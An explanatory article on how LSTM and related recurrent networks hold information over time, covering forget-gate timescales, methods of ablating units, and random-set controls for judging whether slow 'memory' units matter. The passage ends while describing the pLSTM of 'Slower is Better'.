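# Ablating the Long-Range Memory Units of Recurrent Networks

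## How a recurrent network keeps information over time

A recurrent neural network processes sequences, such as text, speech or sensor readings. It takes in one element at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it recomputes at every step from the new element and the previous hidden state. The network has no other access to earlier elements, so a word from a hundred steps ago can affect the output only if the hidden state still holds information about it. Each number in the hidden state is the value of one component of the network, called a unit.

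Some units in a recurrent network change at every step, while others hold nearly the same value for many steps. Since 2019 researchers have looked for the long-holding units, switched them off and measured what the network could no longer do. They began with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997, and have recently moved on to state-space models such as Mamba, whose state follows a linear update with learned decay. Understanding these experiments requires knowing how a unit holds a value, which is easiest to see in the LSTM.

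### The recurrent update

In the plain form of the network the update is one line, which Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, write as

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state. The matrices $W_x$ and $W_h$ contain the weights, $b$ is a list of constants called biases, and tanh squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Training sets the weights and biases, and the trained network applies the same ones at every step. For a ten-word sentence, it repeats the same calculation ten times, each time using the next word and the latest hidden state.

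This equation has no term that copies an old value forward, so a plain recurrent network that has to hold a number for fifty steps must recompute it through tanh at every step, while new input keeps arriving. Tallec and Ollivier point out that inserting a few blanks between the elements of the input can make a task impossible for such a network to learn.

A recurrent network learns by passing an error signal backwards through the steps, but the signal tends to shrink on the way, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explains why. Each step back multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the unit's activation function. For the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, that slope never exceeds 0.25, so the signal shrinks at every step where the weight is smaller than 4. The shrinkage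 compounds, so events far back in the sequence have almost no influence on what the network learns.

### The LSTM and its gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed a unit with its own store, called a memory cell. The cell was connected to itself with a fixed weight of 1.0, so a stored number carried over to the next step unchanged. Two gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1, controlled writing to the cell and reading from it. On artificial data, networks with these units could use information from more than 1,000 steps earlier.

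The original cell had no way to erase. On a continuous stream of input, with no marked ends at which to reset the network, the stored values could grow until the network broke down. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, identified this weakness and added a forget gate, with which a cell can learn to reset itself. At every step the modern LSTM, in the notation that Chien, Turek and colleagues (2021) use in *Slower is Better*, first calculates three gates and a candidate value for storage:

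$$f_t = \sigma(U_f x_t + W_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i x_t + W_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o x_t + W_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(U_c x_t + W_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

The new stored value combines the candidate with the old content of the cell:

$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

The unit's activation is then a gated reading of that store:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

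Here $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid and $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit, so each unit has its own three gates, stored value $c$ and activation $h$. The stored values form the cell state, and the activations form the hidden state, which other units receive.

The network stores its memory in $c_t$. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value is kept, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$ is added. The stored value stays unchanged when $f_t = 1$ and $i_t = 0$, and the candidate replaces it when $f_t = 0$ and $i_t = 1$. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the stored value passes to the hidden state, so a unit whose output gate stays near 0 can hold a value for a long time without affecting the rest of the network. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a well-trained LSTM can retain information for several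 hundred steps.

### How fast a stored value decays

Suppose a unit holds the value $c_0$, nothing new enters the cell after that, and the forget gate stays at a constant $f$. After one step the cell contains $f c_0$, after two steps $f \cdot f c_0$, and after $t$ steps

$$c_t = f^t c_0 = e^{-t/T} c_0, \qquad T = -\frac{1}{\ln f}$$

The two forms are equal because $f = e^{\ln f}$. $T$ is the unit's timescale, the number of steps a stored value takes to fall to $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of its initial value.

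With the forget gate fixed at $f = 0.97$, the timescale is about 33 steps. Half of the value remains after about 23 steps, because $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.97 \approx 22.8$, and about 0.2 percent remains after 200 steps. Chien and colleagues simulate this case to show how quickly an ordinary LSTM loses information, and they propose a gate that makes information decay more slowly, following a power law.

What sets $f$ for a given unit? Its gate depends on the current input, on the hidden state and on the bias $b_f$. If the contributions of input and hidden state average out around zero, the gate hovers around $\sigma(b_f)$, and the timescale becomes $T = 1/\ln(1 + e^{-b_f})$. A single constant per unit then fixes the order of magnitude of its memory, as these values calculated from the formulas show:

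| Forget-gate bias | Forget gate $f$ | Timescale (steps) | Half left after (steps) | Left after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | practically nothing |
| 2 | 0.88 | 8 | 5 | practically nothing |
| 3.5 | 0.97 | 33 | 23 | 0.2% |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 99 | 69 | 13% |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 82% |

Long-range memory almost always requires a forget-gate value within a few hundredths of 1. The older practice of initializing every forget-gate bias to 1 or 2 gives a timescale of only 3 to 8 steps, which Tallec and Ollivier judged reasonable for medium-range dependencies but inadequate for long ones. They proposed spreading the biases out by drawing a random number between 1 and $T_{max} - 1$ for each unit, where $T_{max}$ is the longest dependency expected in the data, and using its logarithm as the forget-gate bias. The input-gate bias gets the opposite sign, so a unit that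 keeps its content also admits little new information. Networks initialized this way did far better than ordinary ones on artificial memory tasks with delays of up to 2,000 steps. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) still describes this scheme, called chrono initialization, as popular.

These are starting values, and training can change them, as *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) stresses. Researchers can also change a network's timescale after training. In *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, Hirschi (2026) took an LSTM trained to predict the moisture of wildfire fuels that respond to the weather over about 10 hours. By adjusting a small fraction of its parameters, he made it predict the moisture of fuels with response times of 1, 100 and 1,000 hours, about as accurately as established methods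 that change many more parameters.

The formula for $T$ assumes no further input and no influence from other units, which is rarely true in use. Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, examined how much this matters by asking how much a small change to the state at an earlier step $t_0$ would change the state at step $t$. If the recurrent weights have no effect, the change is scaled by the product of the forget gates between the two steps, so the same decay holds even while input keeps arriving. The recurrent weights add terms that can outweigh the gates.

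They then measured how strongly each input step affected an LSTM's error on two tasks, one of which was recognizing handwritten digits received pixel by pixel. Before training, the effect fell off exponentially with distance, as the gate formula implies, but after training it no longer did. So the gate-derived timescale is how long a unit would hold a value on its own, and a trained network may keep information for much longer by passing it among its units.

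### The spread of timescales in a trained language model

Nobody has to set the timescales by hand, and it is worth knowing what training produces when left alone. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, started from a prediction about language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word. In English text, the statistical dependence between two words falls off with their distance $t$ roughly as a power law, $t^{-d}$ for some constant $d$. That is slower than any exponential, while each LSTM unit decays exponentially. A population of units with different timescales can still get the curve right on average. If the timescales follow the distribution

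$$P(T) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(d)}\, T^{-d-1} e^{-1/T}$$

where $\Gamma(d)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, then the average of $e^{-t/T}$ over all units equals $(t+1)^{-d}$ exactly. This is an inverse gamma distribution with shape $d$ and scale 1. Most of its mass lies at short timescales, with a long thin tail of slow units.

To test the prediction, they trained a three-layer LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of just under a million training words, and calculated each unit's timescale from its average forget gate value over test text. The timescales ran from 0 to 150 steps, and more than 90 percent were below 10. An inverse gamma distribution with shape 1.4 fitted them best. With a scale of 1, that distribution would put about 3 percent of units above 10 steps and one in 300 above 50.

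The control experiment is more persuasive. Mahto and colleagues generated an artificial corpus in which each word depends only on the word before it, using word-pair frequencies from the same text, and trained the same network on it. The long tail of timescales disappeared, and a narrow peak around half a step described them best, which corresponds to a gate that discards about 86 percent of the stored value at every step. The slow units in the first network therefore came from long-range structure in real text, not from the architecture alone.

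The evidence for the long tail is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape, because the inverse gamma was compared only with a narrow peak. Other long-tailed distributions might fit equally well. Averaging the gate also hides when a unit forgets. For example, two units' gates might both average 0.95 over 100 steps. If one gate stays at 0.95 throughout, its unit retains 36 percent of a stored value after 20 steps. If the other gate is 1 for 95 steps and 0 for the remaining five, its unit can keep a value intact for 95 steps. The formula gives both units a timescale of just under 20 steps.

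Later theory suggests that training may not always produce such a spread of timescales. *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) models training as a random process in which the timescales may become mostly short or stay broadly spread, depending on the architecture and training conditions. According to *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025), if the training signal fades exponentially with distance, the longest dependency a network can learn grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. A mixture of timescales slows the fading, which lets the network learn longer dependencies.

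### Slow, informative, used

A slow unit does not necessarily contain information about the distant past, and even if it does, the network may not use that information. It is easy to assume both when a network has a handful of slow units among many fast ones, because the slow units look like an obvious place for long-range memory.

A unit can change slowly without storing information about the input. If its forget gate is at 0.999 and its input gate is near 0, its value hardly changes, whatever the input is. Conversely, two fast units can preserve a value long after either would have lost it alone, by passing it back and forth through the recurrent weights. Whether a unit is informative therefore has to be measured separately from its speed, for instance by changing an early part of the input and checking whether the unit's later value changes too.

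A unit may hold information without affecting the network's answer. Its output gate may be closed when the information is needed, or the weights leading out of it may be too small. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record from living brains. In *Neural timescales from a computational perspective*, Zeraati, Levina and colleagues (2024) review many studies in which the timescales of neurons correlate with task performance, and note that establishing a causal role would require precise control over the network, which is hard to get in an animal. They also warn that the decay rate fitted to a neuron's activity does not in general equal the neuron's own time constant, because connections and input also shape the activity.

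The control is possible in an artificial network, and Mahto and colleagues measured all of these properties in one model. They built a second LSTM and fixed the timescales of its 1,150 middle-layer units in advance, with 80 percent below 20 steps and the rest ranging into the thousands. After training, the average forget gate values closely matched the assigned timescales, so the units were slow or fast as intended. They then removed a word from the input and tracked how long the cell state differed as a result. The difference faded more slowly in units with longer timescales, so these units kept information about older words.

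Ablation can test whether the network used those traces. It involves disabling chosen units in a trained network, without retraining, to see what the network can no longer do. Mahto and colleagues sorted the middle layer's units by timescale into 23 groups of 50 and set the output of one group at a time to zero. Disabling units with timescales of 20 to 300 steps most worsened predictions of rare words, which tend to depend on the wider topic of a text. Predictions of the most frequent words worsened instead when the fastest units were disabled.

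The model was therefore using its slow units. But the researchers had built those units in by design, and removing fifty at a time can't show whether the damage came from all fifty or from two of them. The experiment also leaves open whether long-range memory in an ordinary network, where training alone determines which units become slow, depends on a few such units, so that removing them makes the network fail.

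## How units are silenced, and why random units are silenced too

In an ordinary network, researchers have to pick out the slow units after training and remove a few at a time. The resulting damage is hard to interpret on its own, because removing any five units may do some harm, and how much also depends on how the researchers remove them.

### The order of the experiment

Researchers first run the trained network on one set of sequences and score every unit, for example by its average forget gate value. They then disable the five or fifty highest-scoring units and test the network on a second set of sequences that wasn't used to choose them. They measure its performance on one task that requires information from far back in the sequence and another that requires only recent input. They repeat this test with many randomly chosen groups of the same size.

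The sequences used to choose the units have to be separate from those used to test them, because every measurement contains noise. Suppose that none of a network's 128 units matters for a task. Researchers silence them one at a time, and because the test has a limited number of sentences, the measured change in accuracy varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The five units that seem most important will then each appear to lower accuracy by about 4 points when silenced, purely by chance. On the same sentences, silencing those five would appear to reduce accuracy more than silencing almost any random five, but the effect would disappear on new sentences.

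Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, which has direct access to earlier words instead of carrying a hidden state. They avoided this problem by selecting components on 1,000 examples per task and measuring the damage on 200 others. The risk is greatest when researchers select units by the damage that silencing them causes. Sorting units by their forget-gate bias, in contrast, uses no sequences.

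The short-range task helps show whether the damage concerns memory. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, tested whether a network gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in "the boy greets the guy" and in "the boy near the car greets the guy". The subject and verb are the same, but the network has to keep track of the subject for longer in the second sentence. If removing units lowers long-range accuracy from 92 to 60 percent and short-range accuracy from 99 to 97, most of the damage depends on distance. However, the short-range task is also easier, and a general disturbance may greatly reduce accuracy on a hard task while barely affecting an easy one. Removing random units helps rule this out, because it should produce the same pattern if the cause is a general disturbance.

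### Ways of silencing a unit

Researchers can disable an LSTM unit at several points. If they set its activation $h$ to zero at every step, the other units receive nothing from it, although its cell keeps updating the stored value $c$. This removes everything the unit contributes to the network, including its response to the current input. They can instead set only the carried-over part of the update, $f_t c_{t-1}$, to zero at every step. The unit then still responds to the current input but can't keep anything in its own cell from one step to the next.

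A third option is to clear the stored value once, at a chosen moment, and let the network run on. The unit loses what it had stored but can start storing again immediately. As long as the gates behave as before, the difference between the cell's value and what it would have been without the clearing shrinks at the unit's usual rate of decay, so a slow unit takes much longer to recover than a fast one. Researchers can vary the moment to find out when the network needed the old information. They have used a one-step version of this method on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

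Wherever in the computation researchers silence a unit, they replace its value with another, and the rest of the network computes with the replacement. The simplest replacement is zero. Researchers can also use the unit's mean over many inputs or, in resampling, its value on a different, randomly chosen input.

Silencing a unit by setting it to zero may give it a value it never normally takes. Suppose a unit normally sits at −0.8 and varies between −0.85 and −0.75. Zeroing it raises its value by about 0.8 at every step, sixteen times its largest normal deviation. Suppose also that this unit feeds into a second unit's forget gate with a weight of −2, and that the gate's total input is normally 3.5. The gate value is then 0.97, which gives the second unit a timescale of about 33 steps. Zeroing the first unit lowers the gate's input by 1.6, to 1.9, which reduces the gate value to 0.87 and the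 timescale to about 7 steps.

Zeroing the first unit would make the network's memory collapse even if that unit stored no information, because its steady value of −0.8 acted like a bias. Replacing its value with the mean would keep the second unit's timescale within its original range of 30 to 37 steps. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference by splitting a component's value into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zeroing removes both, while mean replacement removes only the deviation, so the two methods test different notions of importance.

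Slow units are especially likely to sit away from zero. With constant gates, a cell's average value settles where the average gain per step equals the average loss:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{i}{1 - f}\,\bar{\tilde{c}}$$

Suppose the candidate values average 0.02 and the input gate is at 0.5. A fast unit with a forget gate of 0.5 then has an average stored value of 0.02, while a slow unit with a forget gate of 0.97 has an average of 0.33. The same small bias produces an average about seventeen times as large in the slow unit. A correspondingly smaller input gate on the slow unit would prevent this. Otherwise, zeroing slow units shifts the network more than zeroing fast ones, regardless of what information either kind holds.

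Setting a unit to its mean can also give it a value it never normally takes. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the values of many neurons in transformers. Most centred on zero, but a minority did not, and some had two peaks, neither at zero. A memory unit could easily have two peaks as well, at −0.9 after a singular subject and +0.9 after a plural one. Its mean would be 0, which it never takes. Pochinkov and colleagues propose using the most common value instead, but here that would be one of the two peaks, so the network would process every sentence as if its subject had the same grammatical number.

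Resampling always gives a unit a realistic value, but that value may be wrong for the sentence. Suppose the network relies entirely on this unit and gives the right verb form a probability of 0.95. If the unit is set to a neutral value, the network gives both forms 0.5. If the unit takes its value from another sentence, the network gives the right form 0.95 half of the time and 0.05 the other half. Accuracy is about 50 percent either way, but the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right form, is 0.69 with the neutral value and 1.52 with the resampled one. Both methods remove the same information, yet resampling looks more than twice as harmful by this measure.

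### The best constant replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from ablating a component into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component provided about the current input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input like a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Measuring a component's importance means measuring deletion alone, so Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component's information.

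Their answer is to replace the component's value with the constant that does least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $X$, $M(X, a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_X$ averages over inputs. To find $a^*$, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks.

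No replacement that ignores the current input can achieve a lower average loss than $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can at best match it. The average loss from resampling is an average over the losses of many constants, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Any damage these methods cause beyond that of $a^*$ must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson measured how large that additional damage is in GPT-2 small, a transformer language model from 2019. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model has to supply "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zeroing, 33.0 percent as much as mean replacement and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. About nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from using zero as the replacement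 value.

The choice of method also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of a more careful method, which took the replacement value from a sentence identical except for the names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.590 for zeroing.

Optimal ablation has some limits that matter for memory units. If a component always sends a strong signal, it may have no neutral value. Li and Janson also concede that tuning the constant might activate a mechanism the model didn't previously use for the task. Zeroing and mean replacement need no tuning, but the best constants for optimal ablation depend on which other components are missing, so a researcher who compares five chosen units with 1,000 random sets would have to tune the constants 1,001 times.

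Setting silenced units to zero is reasonable in a network trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step so that the network learns to work when some units are zero. Li and Janson accept that zeroing measures deletion accurately in such a network, but they add that dropout encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes any single component look less important.

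### How far the method changes the result

Several studies have compared the methods on the same components. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani found that the accuracy lost under zeroing and under mean replacement correlated at 0.97 for large components and at 0.80 to 0.86 for individual neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found similar losses under the two methods after removing five attention heads, the components a transformer uses to draw information from earlier words. The heads had been chosen for their effect on school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 40.6 percentage points with zeroing and 36.3 with mean replacement.

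In two studies, resampling, which replaces a unit's value with one from a random input, reduced performance more than replacing it with the mean. Pochinkov and colleagues silenced a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model that predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly 60 percent of the time when intact. Accuracy fell to 51.3 percent with the most common value, 49.7 with the mean and 48.0 with zero, but to between 18 and 27 percent with resampling. Their random inputs included strings of random characters, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be with ordinary text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested the reverse operation, in which researchers silence everything except a selected group of components and measure the remaining performance. Resampling again left less than mean replacement did. The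 paper warns that researchers who had used another method might have selected a different group.

The methods agree less on exact rankings. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scored how well single removals pick out a known class of attention heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zeroing scored 0.603, resampling 0.691 and mean replacement 0.753. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided the same model into 24 groups of components and found that the same group mattered most for recalling facts under zeroing and mean replacement, although the size of the effect differed.

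So a very large effect usually appears with either method, but its exact size and the ranking of the less important components may change. All of these comparisons used transformers, where a replacement value passes through a fixed number of layers. In a recurrent network, its effects feed back into the network at every step, and the forget-gate example above shows how a constant shift can shorten the memory of units that were not silenced. This makes the case for repeating the experiment with a second method stronger in a recurrent network than in a transformer.

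### Random sets as a null distribution

Even with a good replacement value, a drop of 20 points means little until one knows what other units would have cost. Researchers find out by silencing random sets of the same size in the same way. The resulting damages form a null distribution, the spread of results to expect if the selection had been no better than a lottery. The chosen set's position in that distribution gives the p-value:

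$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets at least as damaging}}{1 + \text{number of random sets}}$$

If the selection were worthless, the chosen set would be one more random draw, equally likely to take any rank. The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the chosen set itself and keeps $p$ above zero. If 3 of 1,000 random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, $p = 4/1001$, or about 0.004. With only three random sets, $p$ can't fall below 0.25, however much damage silencing the chosen units does. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets.

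Strictly, this argument requires drawing the random sets from all units, including the chosen ones. Many studies draw only from the other units, which makes the random sets look less harmful. The difference is small when five of 1,000 units are chosen, but considerable when fifty of 128 are.

Silencing different random sets of units can have very different effects. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares damaged models with people who have lost words through brain damage. Its results varied between selections of units by 23.6 percent of their mean with zeroing, but by only 5.3 percent with added noise. The paper attributes the variation to some sets of units being critical and others redundant.

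In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues silenced channels, the counterpart of units, in recurrent state-space models and measured how strongly the network still recalled which token had followed an earlier one. Their results table doesn't define the sign of a change, but the text implies that positive numbers are losses. If so, removing the chosen 10 percent of Mamba's channels reduced the recall signal by 94.2 percent, and removing a random 10 percent reduced it by 58.3 percent. Removing a random 5 percent reduced it by only 6.2 percent, and removing a random 1 percent nearly doubled it. In Falcon-Mamba, removing a random 1 percent did more harm than removing the chosen 1 percent. The table gives only one random result per setting and no measure of spread, so we can't tell whether a 58 percent loss is typical of removing a random 10 percent or an unlucky draw.

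More test text doesn't solve this problem. Testing one random set on 100,000 sentences gives a very precise measure of the damage from that set, but doesn't show how the damage varies between sets. Researchers want to know whether the chosen units differ from other units, so the relevant sample size is the number of random sets drawn. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports a loss of 40.6 points with a standard deviation of 6.8 across four subsamples of the test data. That standard deviation measures how the damage from silencing those five heads varies with the questions, and it gives no information about other heads. Similarly, a claim about LSTMs in general requires several separately trained networks, because any number of random sets from one network describes only that network.

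### Matching the random units

Even a large number of random units can be a poor comparison, because the chosen units may differ from them in ways unrelated to memory. In a two-layer network, for instance, units in the second layer feed directly into the output. If all the chosen units are in the second layer and half of the random ones are in the first, the comparison partly measures the difference between layers.

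Activity and output weight also matter, because silencing a unit changes the next unit's input by the change in the silenced unit's value times the connecting weight. A unit that shifts by 0.8 with a weight of 2 changes that input by 1.6, while one that shifts by 0.1 with a weight of 0.5 changes it by only 0.05. Slow units often have values further from zero, so zeroing them and comparing the result with zeroing random units of different activity and output weight would tend to make slow units look important.

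For a fairer control, researchers can list perhaps ten other units for each chosen unit, all in the same layer and with similar average activity and outgoing weights, and draw one at random from each list. With five chosen units and no overlap between the lists, this still allows 100,000 different sets. Li and Subramani matched their random sets by number and type of component, which removes some of these differences but not those in activity. Researchers who want to know whether slow units matter more than others shouldn't match on speed, though, so that the random sets can include fast units.

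### Five critical units among 128

A small example shows what random removals can detect. Suppose a network has 128 units, of which five are critical for a long-range task. Losing each of them costs 10 points of accuracy, and the other 123 units contribute nothing. The chance that $k$ random removals miss all five is

$$\frac{\binom{123}{k}}{\binom{128}{k}}$$

where the brackets count the ways of choosing $k$ units from 123 and from 128. For $k = 5$ this is 0.82, and for $k = 50$ it is 0.08.

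| Units removed at random | Chance of missing all five | Average number of critical units hit | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1.95 | 19.5 |

Removing the five critical units lowers accuracy by 50 points, 25 times the average loss from removing five random units. Removing fifty units that include the critical five also lowers accuracy by 50 points, but removing fifty random units lowers it by nearly 20, so the ratio falls to 2.5. Small sets are therefore much more informative. The other 123 of the 128 units have no effect here, and accuracy falls steadily as more random units are removed only because the results are averaged over draws. Someone who looked only at the random removals might conclude from this steady fall that memory is spread over the whole network.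 The individual results are more informative than their mean. With five random removals, 82 percent of draws cause no loss, 17 percent cause a loss of exactly 10 points and about 1 percent cause a larger loss.

The result also depends on how the effects of removing units combine. Suppose that losing any one of the five critical units makes the network fail completely. Then 18 percent of random sets of five also make it fail, so the set of all five critical units has a p-value of about 0.18, which isn't significant even though the researchers found exactly the right units. Removing units one at a time would resolve this, since only 5 of the 128 would have any effect. Lakretz and colleagues zeroed each of the 1,300 units in their LSTM in turn, which let them compare every unit with all the others without sampling.

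Researchers have to sample larger sets because there are too many to test. There are about 265 million ways to choose five units out of 128. If 1,000 random sets all do less damage than the chosen one, researchers can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of all sets do as much damage, but that could still be nearly 800,000 sets. This shows that the chosen units matter more than typical ones, but it doesn't rule out other sets that matter as much. The task may also rely on units whose loss does harm only when they are silenced together.

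### Language units in transformers

Neuroscientists locate the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its response to sentences with its response to strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to transformer language models. They presented 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and ranked all units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences. They then zeroed the top 0.125 to 1 percent of units in ten models and tested the models on three collections of language tasks. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units chosen at random from the rest, repeating the draw three times per model.

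Zeroing the most language-selective 0.125 percent of units, about 160 of the 131,072 in a model such as LLaMA-3-8B, lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. When the most selective 1 percent were zeroed, the models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" and produced fragments or repeated syllables. When a random 1 percent were zeroed instead, four of the five models shown still finished the sentence correctly, and the fifth wrote that the fox jumped over a lamb.

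AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units on different material from the tests, so selection noise can't explain the result. With only three random draws per model, $p$ can't be lower than 0.25 for any one model. But if the chosen units did more damage than all three random sets in each of ten models, chance would produce that less than once in a million times. A greater weakness is that they drew the random units from anywhere else in the model, without matching them to the chosen units by layer or activity. Zeroing units that respond strongly to sentences may disturb the model more just because those units have larger values.

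The result also doesn't establish that these units serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without them can't do any task posed in words. Li and Subramani directly tested whether components are specific to a task. On most tasks, removing the large components selected for that task lowered accuracy more than removing matched random ones. But removing large components selected for other, often unrelated tasks lowered it almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one selection method and 5.4 under another. For individual neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points.

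A memory experiment can include the same check by silencing units selected for a short-range task. If silencing them reduces long-range performance as much as silencing the supposed memory units does, the supposed memory units are probably ones that the network needs for everything.

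## Late-resetting units in an LSTM trained to copy a sequence

In *Slower is Better*, the 2021 study that proposed a gate with power-law decay, Chien and colleagues trained networks to memorize ten symbols and repeat them after a long delay. They hadn't assigned any unit to store the symbols, but after training, about 25 of the 128 units in their new network did not reset during the delay. Accuracy fell faster when they silenced those units first than when they silenced units in random order. They concluded that the network stores the sequence in a small subset of its units.

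### The copy task

The network receives ten symbols, each drawn at random from a set of eight. A long run of identical dummy symbols follows, then a signal, after which the network has to output the ten symbols in their original order. With only three symbols and a delay of four steps, using a dash for the dummy and a colon for the signal, the task looks like this:

```
Input    b d a - - - - : - -
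Output   - - - - - - - b d a
```

The network has to remember every symbol for the same number of steps, seven in this example and 210 in the full task with a delay of 200. Chien and colleagues used delays of 200, 500 and 1,000 steps. There are about 1.07 billion possible sequences of ten symbols, and the training set contained 100,000, so a network can't succeed by recognizing sequences from training.

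They measured accuracy as the share of the ten symbols that the network reproduced correctly. Guessing at random among the eight possible symbols gives 12.5 percent. Their supplement lists chance as one in nine, which would be right if the guesses also included the dummy.

The training loss is harder to interpret. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes the best strategy without memory, which is to output dummies until the signal and then guess. This gives an average loss of $10 \ln 8 / (T + 20)$ for a delay of $T$, or about 0.095 at 200 steps, which looks low only because 210 of the 220 outputs are dummies. In that paper's experiments, neither a plain recurrent network nor an LSTM beat this baseline. In *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* (2019), only one of the architectures compared fully solved the task at a delay of 2,000 steps.

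### Chrono initialization

Chien and colleagues compared their network with a plain LSTM and with an LSTM that started from chrono initialization, the scheme that spreads forget-gate biases over a range of timescales. Tallec and Ollivier derived it by asking what a network needs in order to handle the same input at a fraction of the speed. If the input slows down by a factor of ten, the network's own changes have to slow down by the same factor. At each step, a plain recurrent network then has to move only a fraction $\alpha = 0.1$ of the way from its old state $h_t$ to the state $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ that its ordinary update would give:

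$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \alpha\,(\hat{h}_{t+1} - h_t)$$

A share $1 - \alpha$ of the old state survives each step, so the network forgets over roughly $1/\alpha = 10$ steps. In an LSTM, the input gate replaces $\alpha$ and the forget gate replaces $1 - \alpha$. To remember for about $T$ steps, a unit therefore needs a forget gate near $1 - 1/T$ and an input gate near $1/T$. Chrono biases produce exactly these values when the other inputs to the gates are zero.

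For the copy task, Tallec and Ollivier set the longest timescale to one and a half times the delay, as did Chien and colleagues. At a delay of 200 steps, about two thirds of the units start with a timescale above 100 steps and only about 3 percent with one below 10. In Mahto and colleagues' ordinary language model, most units had a timescale below 10. A chrono network therefore starts training with far more slow units than copying ten symbols seems to require.

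### A forget gate that depends on the time since the last reset

With a constant forget gate, a stored value decays exponentially. Chien and colleagues wanted the value to shrink instead to $(n + 1)^{-p}$ of its original size after $n$ steps, for some exponent $p$. This requires the gate to depend on how long the value has been in the cell, so each unit also keeps a reference time $k_t$.

At step $t$ the unit first calculates a reset gate from the current input and the previous hidden state:

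$$r_t = \sigma(U_r x_t + W_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

It uses this gate to update the reference time:

$$k_t = r_t \, t + (1 - r_t)\, k_{t-1}$$

When $r_t = 1$, the reference time jumps to the present, and when $r_t = 0$, it stays where it was. The forget gate then follows from the time that has passed since:

$$f_t = \left(\frac{t - k_t + 1}{t - k_t + \varepsilon}\right)^{-p}$$

The constant $\varepsilon = 0.001$ keeps the training signal finite when a unit resets. Each unit learns its own exponent between 0 and 1, starting from a random value. Chien and colleagues also replaced the input gate with $1 - f_t$, a simplification from *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, so a unit adds new content only to the extent that it discards the old. They call the result the pLSTM.

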